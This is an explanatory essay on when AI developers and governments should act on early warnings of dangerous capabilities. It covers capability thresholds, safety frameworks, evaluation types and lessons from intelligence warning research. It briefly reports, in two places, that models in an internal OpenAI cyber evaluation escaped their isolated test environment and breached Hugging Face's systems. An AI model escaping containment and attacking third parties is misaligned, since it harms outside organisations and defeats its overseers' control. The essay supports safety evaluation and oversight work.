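# When to Act on Early Warnings of Dangerous AI Capabilities

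## What is an early warning of a dangerous AI capability?

Developers of the most capable AI models, and some governments, test those models for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as designing weapons or breaking into protected computer networks. They want to find such an ability before anyone can use it. An *early warning* is a judgement that a specific danger of this kind is near or already present, passed to someone who can act on it. The observable results and events that support the judgement are *early warning indicators*. For example, a test score in a spreadsheet is an indicator, but it becomes part of a warning only when someone concludes from it that a danger is close and tells a person with the authority to respond.

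OpenAI gave two warnings about its model Astra in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Astra may have been just as dangerous in August as in September, but the evidence was weaker. People disagree about how strong such evidence must be to justify delaying a release, adding safeguards, pausing training or intervening by law.

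### The danger and the scale

Suppose a developer fears that its next AI model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Before it can test for that, it needs a *threat model*, which describes who could cause which harm, how, and what the AI model would add. Here the person has an undergraduate science degree, the harm is a mass-casualty outbreak, and the AI model would add practical guidance that such a person could otherwise get only from an expert. The size of that addition is called *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI model than without it.

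The *capability threshold* is the level of capability at which the model would pose severe risk without further safeguards. *Safety frameworks* are published policies that tie these thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, places one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and places one where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's wording is mainly about what a person could do with the model, while Google's implicitly also covers how many people would try.

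If a developer learns of the danger only when the model reaches the capability threshold, it is too late to prepare. Developers can therefore set a lower *alert threshold*, which a model should reach first. Reaching it prompts a closer look or a response. The distance between the two thresholds is the *safety buffer*.

```
 weaker                                                   stronger
 model                                                    model
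   |---------------------|======================|------------->
                         |    safety buffer     |
                  alert threshold     capability threshold
```

At Google the alert threshold sits only "marginally earlier" than the capability threshold, to cover the chance that a model crosses the higher mark before the next full round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan. Usually the plan centres on safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model still far from the capability threshold, however, the plan may include changing the alert threshold itself. Crossing the line thus obliges the company to look, and leaves open what it does next. (Google also has Tracked Capability Levels, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*,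 added in an update of April 2026. These mark less extreme harms, and a model can reach one without being close to severe harm.)

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the moment the danger becomes real, whereas the safety buffer is a gap in capability. When that moment comes depends on the threat model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, points out that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a significant concern only once a model is widely available. Lead time for that threat therefore lasts until release, but it may end during training if the threat is a sophisticated attacker who could steal the model from the developer's servers.

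### From a score to a decision

Suppose a developer gives its model 200 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The model answers 124 correctly, or 62 per cent. Its predecessor scored 45 per cent, and practising virologists average 60. (All of these figures are invented.) This is a *capability evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do in a given field. The score applies only to one version of the model under one set-up, and it can misstate what that version can do. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may refuse questions it could answer, which lowers its score, so some developers keep a test version that refuses less. If the questions leaked into the training data, the score is too high.

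*Elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, matters as much. An attacker with time and better tools may get more out of the model than the testers did. In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing under a safety framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

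Someone then has to decide what a result of 62 per cent shows about the model's capability, which the Forum's report describes as one of the hardest parts of the work. Developers commonly reason from bottlenecks. If specialists believe that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, and a novice using the model still performs far below expert level, the developer can rule out the danger. The reasoning is much weaker in the other direction. If a model beats virologists by two points on written questions, that does not show that a beginner would succeed in the laboratory with its help. To test this, the developer can run a controlled trial in which some novices have the model, others have only ordinary online resources, and both groups attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

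Trials also have faults, and can either overstate or understate the danger. They can overstate it because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to find. They can understate it because a real effect is hard to distinguish from chance when there are few participants. The specialists may also have picked the wrong bottleneck to test. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at inventing new biological threats but helps an attacker in a way nobody tested.

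A developer may end with a *cannot-rule-out finding*, meaning that its tests no longer show the model to be below a capability threshold. This is weaker than a finding that the model is above the threshold, and a careless summary can easily confuse the two. Anthropic came close to such a finding in February 2026 for a threshold on automating entry-level AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

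A finding becomes a warning when the testers pass it on. In the example, they might write to the company's leadership: "We can no longer rule out that this model would let people with basic training carry out steps that now need an expert. We advise against release without further safeguards." The testers' doubts are the easiest thing to lose at this stage. The Forum's report favours keeping assessors separate from decision-makers so that project pressures do not affect the technical judgement. But this means the person deciding has probably never seen the tests and depends on a summary. A two-page note that leaves out the refusals and the small sample will seem more certain than the work behind it, whether it overstates or understates the danger.

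The route can also change. In its first framework, of December 2023, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to monitor risks and report regularly to an internal advisory group. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, the company has since dissolved that team and given its duties to other groups.

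The last step is to decide which measures to take. An *action threshold* is the probability of danger above which a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it varies by measure. A ten per cent chance that the model would help the novice might easily justify an extra filter on biology questions but not cancelling the release. Some developers try to settle part of this in advance through an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and during development too for models that reach "Critical" capability.

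A developer can receive a sound warning and still not act on it because it has already promised customers a launch date. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) advises developers against making firm promises of this kind and against planning their research as though every training run will finish on schedule.

### Where the idea came from

That paper is also the origin of the idea in its present form. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and several research institutes. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) announced the paper on 25 May 2023 and used the name "early warning", which has stuck. Existing tests looked for faults such as bias and false statements. The paper proposed adding tests for extreme risks, with tens of thousands of deaths as one measure of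 "extreme". The new tests would check whether a model had dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it was inclined to use them for harm.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed getting early warnings by testing weaker models. Before a large training run, a developer would test its previous models and small experimental ones to forecast what the new model would be able to do, then test again at intervals during the run. They acknowledged that some capabilities appear only at greater scale, so tests of small models would give no warning of them.

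Companies then wrote versions of the idea into policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, dates the first safety framework to September 2023 and counts twelve developers with one. In that first framework, Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which promised "early warning evaluations" run often enough to give notice before a model reached a threshold.

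Developers are still changing these policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

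### Who receives a warning, and what they can change

| Recipient | Decisions open to it |
|---|---|
| Safety group inside the developer | Ask for more tests or stronger safeguards; recommend for or against release |
| The developer's leadership | Delay or pause training, change the training method, or train a smaller model; hold back or narrow a release; tighten security around the model |
| The developer's board | Question and oversee what leadership decides; in some cases, give or refuse approval |
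| Government testing institute | Run its own tests; press the developer for changes; advise ministers |
| Regulator | Require information; restrict or penalise, where the law gives it that power |

Inside a company, a warning usually has a short path to the people who decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The company's newest account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, but it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board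 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members, then receive the report. Both must explicitly approve when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

Recipients outside the company know less, and their powers vary. A testing institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute can examine a model and argue for changes, but the developer decides whether to release it. Developers may also inform governments directly. Google aims to share information with the authorities when a model has crossed a capability threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which requires much more than an early warning. The law has also begun to add duties. OpenAI (2026) now matches parts of its practice to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and its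 *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on reporting models and safety incidents to outside bodies.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that isn't there. For example, the developer might hold its model back for three months, and a larger trial might then show that novices gain nothing from it. Legitimate users would have gone three months without a useful tool. A *missed warning* is a failure to warn of a real danger, as when testers take a low score at face value, nobody writes to the leadership, and the released model helps novices past the barrier. False alarms are easier to count because each is recorded in a memo and noticed by the product team it delayed.

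The Forum's report notes that developers may lean towards sending too many models for further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This seems right for tests that take days or a couple of weeks. The same reasoning does not automatically apply to halting a training run, where a false alarm is far more expensive. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access.

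Someone who could make either error needs a warning that meets four criteria. A warning is *specific* if the recipient can tell what the harm is, who could cause it and how. It is *probable* enough if the evidence puts the likelihood of danger above the action threshold for the measure under consideration. It is *timely* if the recipient can finish responding before the danger becomes real. It has a *clear implication for action* if the recipient can see a measure within its own power that would reduce the danger.

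## Which properties should a warning have before anyone acts on it?

AI developers are new to a problem that intelligence services, diplomats and disaster agencies have had for decades. Researchers in those fields have studied many failed warnings, and their findings explain why each of the four criteria matters and why a warning rarely meets all four.

### What intelligence analysts learned

During the cold war crises of the late 1940s, American analysts began listing the things a hostile state would probably do before it attacked, such as moving combat units forward or building up supplies. If they saw a state do one of these things, they called it an indication. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo drew on thirty years of this work for the US Department of Defense. She stressed that an indication is only a symptom of what may be coming, and that analysts must reach a judgement long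 before the evidence is complete.

Grabo divided warnings by how much time they leave. *Tactical warning* comes when the attack has started or forces are already moving, too late for a government to plan anything. *Strategic warning* comes early enough for countermeasures, and she thought only this kind helps a policy-maker. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared intelligence failures with successes and found that the successes depended on precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to listen. Leaders often say they want strategic intelligence, but Dahl found it generally too unspecific to make them feel any urgency.

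Grabo and Dahl largely use the same words for different things, Grabo for how late a warning comes and Dahl for how precise it is. A warning can be both precise and early. In 1942 US Navy codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, and roughly when, in time for Admiral Nimitz to position his carriers. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed decades of writing on warning, found that authors use "strategic" and "tactical" in contradictory ways, and recommends phasing out both terms. Specificity and timeliness are separate criteria here because it is clearer to judge precision and time separately.

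Analysts also learned that a warning has to reach someone. Grabo thought a warning useless if only the analysts recognised it, because the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned". People investigating a disaster tend to forget this. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, want researchers to distinguish more clearly between signs of a coming conflict and warnings of it. King's College London's *More About Foresight*, which summarises the research project they worked on, found that most writing about the Rwandan genocide exaggerated the number and quality of the warnings. Reports that merely contained signs of danger looked like warnings in retrospect. Investigators of an AI disaster could easily mistake an old test score for a warning in the same way.

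### Why a vague forecast can still be useful

Suppose seismologists put the chance of a destructive earthquake in a city at 60 per cent over the next thirty years. If the risk is the same every week, the chance in any one week is about 0.06 per cent. The city could sensibly require new buildings to withstand the shaking, because a stronger building protects people whenever the earthquake comes. But evacuating for a week would not be sensible, because the city would have to do it about 1,700 times, on average, to be empty when the earthquake struck. To justify an evacuation, the seismologists would need to know much more precisely when the earthquake will come.

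The forecast is the same in both cases, so it makes more sense to judge whether a warning is adequate for a particular measure than to call it good or bad on its own. Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011) make a similar distinction in *'Worse, Not Better?'*, their study of how the EU tries to prevent wars. Structural prevention, such as development aid or the prospect of EU membership, works over years, and officials can plan it without waiting for a specific warning. Operational prevention has to stop one outbreak of violence within months, weeks or days, so officials need a warning about a particular place.

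For AI, the equivalent of the earthquake forecast might be that within three years some model will probably be able to help novices make biological weapons. That would justify hiring biologists, developing filters and protecting models better against theft, but not holding back the model due out next month, which could be harmless even if the forecast is true.

### Four questions for an evaluation result

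Someone who receives a warning about an AI model can turn the criteria into four questions and ask them for each measure they are considering. The answers below use the earlier invented example of a model that answered 62 per cent of questions on laboratory work with viruses. The measure is a filter on the model's biology answers, which would take four weeks to build.

| Question | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
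|---|---|---|
| Has the warner named the danger? | "People with an undergraduate science degree could use this model to complete a step that now needs an expert." | "The model scored 62 per cent on virology questions." |
| How probable is it? | "We put the chance at 20 to 40 per cent, based on a small trial with novices. The filter is worth its cost at anything above 5." | "There is a potential risk." |
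| Is there time to act? | Release is six weeks away. | Release is six days away, and the leadership refuses to move it. |
| Is it clear who should do what? | "The head of deployment should put a filter on biology answers before release." | "The company should take biological risk seriously." |

The answers depend on one another. Brante and colleagues give the example of a report that country "X" may become unstable, which is of little help to a minister unless it says how likely this is, when it might happen and what the consequences would be. A test score alone is incomplete in the same way. If the testers don't know which step the model helps with, the developer doesn't know which answers to filter, so failing the first question leads to failing the last. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, describes the same problem in conflict prevention, where a monitoring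 system may detect the start of violence but not its causes, and officials then struggle to choose a response.

Warners often express probability in words, but according to Grabo, even people who have spent a long time discussing the same evidence interpret "probably" and "might" quite differently. Some analysts tried to set fixed meanings, such as 60 to 90 per cent for "probable", but many of their colleagues resisted putting precise numbers on such uncertain situations. A range, as in the table, is a reasonable compromise. It shows the recipient how unsure the testers are, and it can still settle the decision if the whole range is above the action threshold.

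Proctor might object to asking for a probability at all. He thinks warning analysts need to attend to possibilities over probabilities, unlike ordinary intelligence analysts, who look for the most likely outcome. This is good advice for deciding what to test, since a developer that looks only for likely dangers will miss the unlikely ones. It is much less useful for deciding whether to act, because almost anything is possible. Grabo rejected the idea that warning analysts should simply assume the worst case. She thought a service that always did so would soon lose all credibility.

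The last question is whether a useful measure exists and whose job it is to recommend it. The warner doesn't have to, and Brante and colleagues point out that a forecast can be relevant without a recommendation. But sometimes no measure would help. Grabo's example is the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, where no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome.

Few real results will clearly pass or fail all four questions. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings belong on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and a developer can grade the answers by degree too. If the testers have named a danger but can't say how probable it is, another test may be sensible. If the danger is probable but they can't say which step the model helps with, a temporary limit on all detailed biology questions may make sense.

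### What it costs to wait for a better warning

The criteria conflict most often because early warnings tend to be vague and uncertain, and waiting for better evidence uses up lead time. The developer in the example might have a weak indication of danger twelve weeks before release. A larger trial with novices would take ten weeks, and the filter would take four. If the developer waits for the trial to finish before starting on the filter, the filter will be ready two weeks after the release date.

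The developer could instead start on both at once. If the trial then shows that novices gain nothing, it has wasted only four weeks of engineering. An early and vague warning can therefore be enough to justify measures that take little effort, including the search for better evidence. Grabo thought prompting that search was one of the main uses of strategic warning. Without strategic warning, an intelligence service may not look for further information, and it may ignore or misread a tactical warning. She believed the US Navy could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor by making full use of its existing reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet.

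However, waiting does not always make a warning more precise. Grabo found that warnings issued shortly before an attack were not necessarily more accurate than earlier ones, partly because new indications often stop appearing just beforehand. Plans can also change. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so warnings that were correct when issued looked like false alarms. This made people doubt the warnings, and when the attack came in May 1940, the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces. A developer that puts off every decision until it has results from the large trial may find that the trial was too small to settle anything.

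There is also a trade-off between specificity and probability, because adding detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. Testers might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model helps novices with at least one step in making a biological weapon, but only a 10 per cent chance that it helps them grow the virus. A developer that insists on both a named step and a high probability before acting may wait indefinitely. It could instead restrict help with every step, though that would get in the way of more legitimate users.

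Recipients can unintentionally encourage vague warnings. Brante and colleagues argue that heavy pressure on experts to avoid mistakes gives them an incentive to write vague forecasts, presumably because these are hard to prove wrong. They also found that the best moment to use a preventive measure is often too early for politicians to support it. A company may have the same difficulty, since its engineers could change a model most easily months before launch, when the danger seems least real to everyone else.

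### Severity, credibility and willingness to listen

Three other things plainly affect whether people act on a warning, and each might seem to deserve a question of its own.

The severity of the harm already counts under probability, because a worse harm justifies acting at a lower probability. Grabo suggested that even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, reported in early December 1941, would probably have led the US to disperse its fleet. A 10 per cent chance of a minor border incident would have justified very little action. A separate question about severity would therefore count it twice. But the recipient can only judge severity if the warner has named the harm.

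It is harder to say how much a source's credibility should count, because people trust sources for both good and bad reasons. The King's College project found that the impact of a warning about violent conflict depended mainly on who gave it. The most influential warners were senior officials who had recently been in the country and whom the recipients saw as one of their own because of personal connections and a similar ideology. Recent experience of a country makes a warning more likely to be true, but a shared ideology doesn't. It seems right to count only a warner's track record and access to evidence when estimating the probability that a warning is true. For an AI company, this means a junior tester who ran the trial may deserve more weight than a trusted executive who read the summary.

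In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on national security in the White House, offer a method for deciding whom to believe. They studied seven cases in which credible experts used data to predict a disaster and decision-makers ignored them. From these they built a "Cassandra Coefficient", named after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. It has four components: the warning itself, the people who must decide, the person making the prediction, and the critics who reject it. Including the critics is useful because weak objections are a reason to take a warning more seriously. But all seven predictions came true, so the cases can't show how many experts with similar data and confidence were wrong. A developer would need to know that before relying on the method. Grabo's remark that somebody was probably right in every warning failure has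 the same weakness, because if enough analysts disagree, one of them will usually be right by chance.

Willingness to listen has caused the most disagreement. In 1978, the political scientist Betts attributed major intelligence failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He doubted that the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or planning for the worst case, would help much, because they either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. Dahl reached a similar conclusion by comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he concluded that analysts had presented information to commanders before both battles, and that the main difference was whether the commanders were receptive to it.

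*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) disputes the habit of blaming leaders. It examines warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and Dahl himself praised it for showing that warnings are rarely as clear or as numerous as they seem in hindsight. Hindsight also complicates Betts's argument, because the "correct estimate" is much easier to identify once the attack has happened. Some leaders do ignore good warnings, but to show this, an investigator has to judge the warning by the information the recipient had at the time.

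Willingness to listen is therefore better treated as a condition for a warning to have any effect than as a fifth property of the warning. Otherwise, a chief executive could make any warning inadequate by refusing to read it. The practical remedy is to agree on part of the response beforehand. Monnier and colleagues call for clear thresholds for action in conflict prevention. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2024) found that the main weakness of the EU's conflict warning system was its lack of mechanisms for sustained preventive action, and proposed agreeing on protocols in advance. If-then commitments apply the same idea to AI.

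### How an AI developer differs from other recipients

Unlike a government preparing for an invasion or an earthquake, an AI developer builds the source of the danger itself. When lead time lasts until release, the developer can extend it by delaying the release. In the example above, it could wait ten weeks for the trial, build the filter and release the model two weeks late. Delay helps much less against theft during training, or if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model.

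The developer also has direct access to the evidence. It can repeat a test, recruit more participants or try harder to bring out what the model can do, so much of its uncertainty depends on how much testing it has chosen to do. Grabo's analysts, by contrast, studied governments that hid their preparations and planted false information, and she considered deception one of the most damaging problems they faced. Inconclusive evidence is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer than for a general. A government institute that sees only what the company shares is closer to the general's position.

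More testing can't remove all the uncertainty. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against the weather that followed, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused with the help of AI. Brante and colleagues note that novel risks are harder to forecast because experts have had no chance to test their theories. Acting on warnings won't supply the record either, because if a developer adds a filter and no attack follows, the developer may never find out whether the filter prevented one.

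A country that ignores a sound warning suffers the attack itself, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI release would fall on people outside the company. A developer that delays a release also loses revenue and perhaps its lead, so its threshold for acting is likely to be higher than the one the public would choose. The people writing the warning are usually the developer's employees, and Brante and colleagues observed that warning staff in bureaucracies consider how a warning will affect their careers.

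A developer has an easier choice than a government in one respect. Grabo pointed out that a government that mobilises its army may provoke the attack it fears. Delaying a release doesn't provoke the danger the developer fears, although it may leave the market to less careful companies, as Anthropic has argued about pausing.

A developer can therefore reasonably require precise evidence before taking drastic measures, as long as it holds the model back while gathering that evidence. But the developer has too much money at stake to be the only judge of whether the evidence is good enough.

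## How specific must a warning be about the danger?

A warning is specific enough when the recipient can use it to choose a measure. That usually requires all four parts of a threat model: who might cause the harm, what the harm is, how it would happen, and what the AI model would add. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that a capability alone is too little because it is a source of risk that leads to harm only in combination with people's motives and the weaknesses of their targets.

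*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. Every attacker already has some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and the AI model supplies others. The same model could take an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory to the top but leave a novice far below. An explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, is little help to someone without centrifuges.

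The choice of safeguard also depends on the attacker. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. One concerns a college-educated person with moderate time and money but no deep expertise, and the other concerns a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Reliable refusals and secure storage of the model would help against both, but they would have to be strong enough to withstand a state's efforts to steal the model or get round its refusals.

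### Making a vague warning usable

Suppose the testers of the invented virology model write to their leadership, "The model is strong at biology." The leadership could order more tests, but little else. The testers could improve the warning in four steps:

1. They name the harm. "The model might help someone cause a deadly outbreak." The leadership now knows to consult biosecurity specialists, but not whether to worry about students or governments.
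2. They name the actor. "It might help someone with a science degree and no laboratory experience." The leadership can concentrate on what ordinary users could get from the public product.
3. They name the route. "It can tell such a person why an experiment has failed, and specialists expect most novices to give up at that point." Engineers can restrict detailed troubleshooting and leave textbook questions alone.
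4. They state what the model adds. "In a trial with a harmless virus, 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model, and 4 of 40 with only a search engine." The leadership can now weigh the size of the effect against the cost of the restriction. (These figures are also invented.)

Even the last version leaves out the remaining barriers, such as obtaining dangerous materials. CSIS wants evaluations to report these barriers and whether the same capability would help defenders. The benefit to defenders matters most for cyberattacks, because a model that finds software flaws quickly helps both attackers and developers who want to repair them. A warning that a model finds many flaws is therefore as incomplete as a warning that it is strong at biology.

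A model can also add to the danger in several ways. Jackson and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that distinguishes four: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a better chance of success at each step, and more damage. Limiting how much each customer can use the model might reduce the number of attacks, but it would do little to reduce the damage from a single successful one.

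Safety frameworks often stop at the third step. OpenAI sets its "High" biological threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. This specifies the actor, the harm and the basis for comparison, but not the amount of help, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the help in the trial above was meaningful. Jackson and colleagues similarly think the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but is too loose to enforce consistently.

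### Which dangers justify a costly response?

A specific warning can still be about a minor danger. Karnofsky and OpenAI each list five conditions for deciding which capabilities deserve expensive preparation. Karnofsky's are for choosing "tripwires", his term for the capability thresholds in if-then commitments. OpenAI uses its list to decide which fields become "Tracked Categories", with their own thresholds and safeguards. The two lists overlap more than is obvious from their wording.

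| Question | Karnofsky | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a believable route to harm? | The capability is connected to a plausible threat model | Plausible |
| Can anyone test for it? | Its description can guide the design of the hardest practical tests | Measurable |
| How bad is the harm? | Some likelihood of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion | Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
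| Does AI make the difference? | Part of the first condition: the risk goes beyond what society already faces | Net new: not possible with the tools of 2021 |
| Could society limit the harm once it starts? | Part of the damage estimate | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| Are the safeguards difficult? | Yes | No such condition |
| Might it emerge soon? | Yes | No such condition |

Karnofsky leaves risks with an easy remedy off his list, because a developer can apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. He also excludes harms that society would learn to contain, such as large-scale fraud, where early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage became too great. Finally, he excludes distant possibilities. He mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, and he imagines AI models working as remote employees would, without a physical presence.

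OpenAI's "net new" condition excludes anything an attacker could already have done in 2021. The fixed date is important because if testers compared each model only with its predecessor, a dozen small gains could add up to a serious danger without any one of them seeming new. CSIS asks what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has, so the same problem arises once those tools include last year's AI models. But that comparison is the right one for deciding whether holding back a particular model would prevent anything.

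The condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes slower harms that people could still fix, which may be why the two lists lead to different conclusions about persuasion. Karnofsky includes a threshold for AI that makes professional persuasion dramatically cheaper, measured for example by the cost of changing one vote. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Influence on voters usually builds gradually, although a manipulated election could be very hard to reverse.

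"Measurable" is the most questionable of OpenAI's five conditions, because being unable to test for a danger doesn't make it smaller. OpenAI partly makes up for this by also studying "Research Categories", such as nuclear and radiological weapons, which don't yet meet all five conditions.

The two lists also set different severity thresholds. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a ransomware attack in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage. If a model made another such attack likely, the damage would be roughly at his lower threshold but far below OpenAI's. It would be well above the $1 billion threshold that Jackson and colleagues give for California's law on frontier AI. The same warning, however specific, could therefore require action under one standard but not another.

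(Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, and OpenAI's conditions apply to its own products. Neither list comes from someone without a stake in the result.)

### The hardest tests a developer could run

Most tests are much easier than the task people fear, so they can rule out a danger when a model fails but show little when it passes. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each threshold with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run within a year or so. For the novice threshold, the model would have to coach a beginner from start to finish through a harmless project as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon. For cyberattacks, specialists like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part.

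A limit eval is useful even if nobody runs it. Once testers have described one, they can design tests that are easier to run and that check for the skills needed to pass it. A model that fails one of these easier tests would probably fail the limit eval too, so the developer can stop there. If a model passes the limit eval, it might still be harmless in the real world, but no further practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

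But a realistic test can be dangerous. Hugging Face was breached in July 2026 when models in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations escaped their isolated test environment. CSIS concludes that, after such failures, testers should not try to reproduce real networks or crises perfectly. For cyberattacks, the most convincing test of a strong model is also the riskiest, so developers may have to act on less specific evidence than Karnofsky hoped for.

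### What ordinary assessments can support

Most testing stops well short of a limit eval. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment, and those that give more specific warnings cost more.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe. The assessment is mostly automated and takes days. It needs little specialist knowledge once suitable tests exist, although specialists can point out what the tests miss. If the new model scores lower on every test, the developer can usually stop there. If it scores higher, the testers can say only that it is better at biology than any model they have judged safe, which is hardly more specific than the vague warning above. General scores can also mislead, because a model that gains a new way to help with laboratory work may need thorough testing even if its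 overall scores are unremarkable.

In a *bottleneck assessment*, testers check whether the model can do the task that specialists believe holds attackers back. For a model close to a threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. Specialists must choose the bottleneck and set a standard of expert performance, and testers must try to misuse the model as an attacker would. The resulting warning can name the actor, the harm and the step in the route, as in the third version above. But the testers have to infer how much the model would help an attacker in practice. They also usually test one model at a time, so they can miss an attacker who gets ideas from one model and practical help from another.

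A *threat simulation assessment* is a controlled trial in which participants attempt a large part of the sequence with or without the AI model. For dangers that involve no human attacker, the model attempts the sequence alone. The simulation directly measures what the model adds and doesn't depend on the specialists having picked the right bottleneck, so it can support all four parts of the warning. However, the developer has to recruit enough participants and deal with legal and safety problems. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests developers might run them periodically instead of for every model.

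As a result, a developer's most specific evidence will often concern an older model, and the developer must argue that the new one is similar enough for the result to apply. The developer also has to limit the warning to what the study participants did. CSIS points out that a study in which non-experts wrote better laboratory protocols with AI help did not show whether they could carry them out.

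### What general indicators leave out

Developers and researchers also follow several measures that aren't tied to any particular harm. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values being better. According to Frontier Model Forum, developers can track it during training, before ordinary tests are useful. Composite indices combine the results of many tests into one number. METR's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Indices and time horizons require a working model, but they make it easy to compare models released years apart.

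Measures of general capability can show early or with little effort that a model is unusually capable, but they don't identify who might cause harm, what the harm would be or how it would happen. For example, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave OpenAI's Astra a score of 167 on its Capabilities Index. Nobody could use that score to choose between filtering answers about biology and improving protection against cyberattacks.

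General indicators can also miss a change in capability. The Forum describes developers who let models below a compute threshold skip further assessment unless they are specialised, such as models trained mainly on biological sequences. A small model of that kind may be dangerous even though it falls below the threshold.

The time horizon has a different problem in that it is now least reliable for the models that most need watching. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR would therefore struggle to tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon, and might miss a sudden jump between them. Measurements in this range will stay unreliable until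 METR has enough longer tasks.

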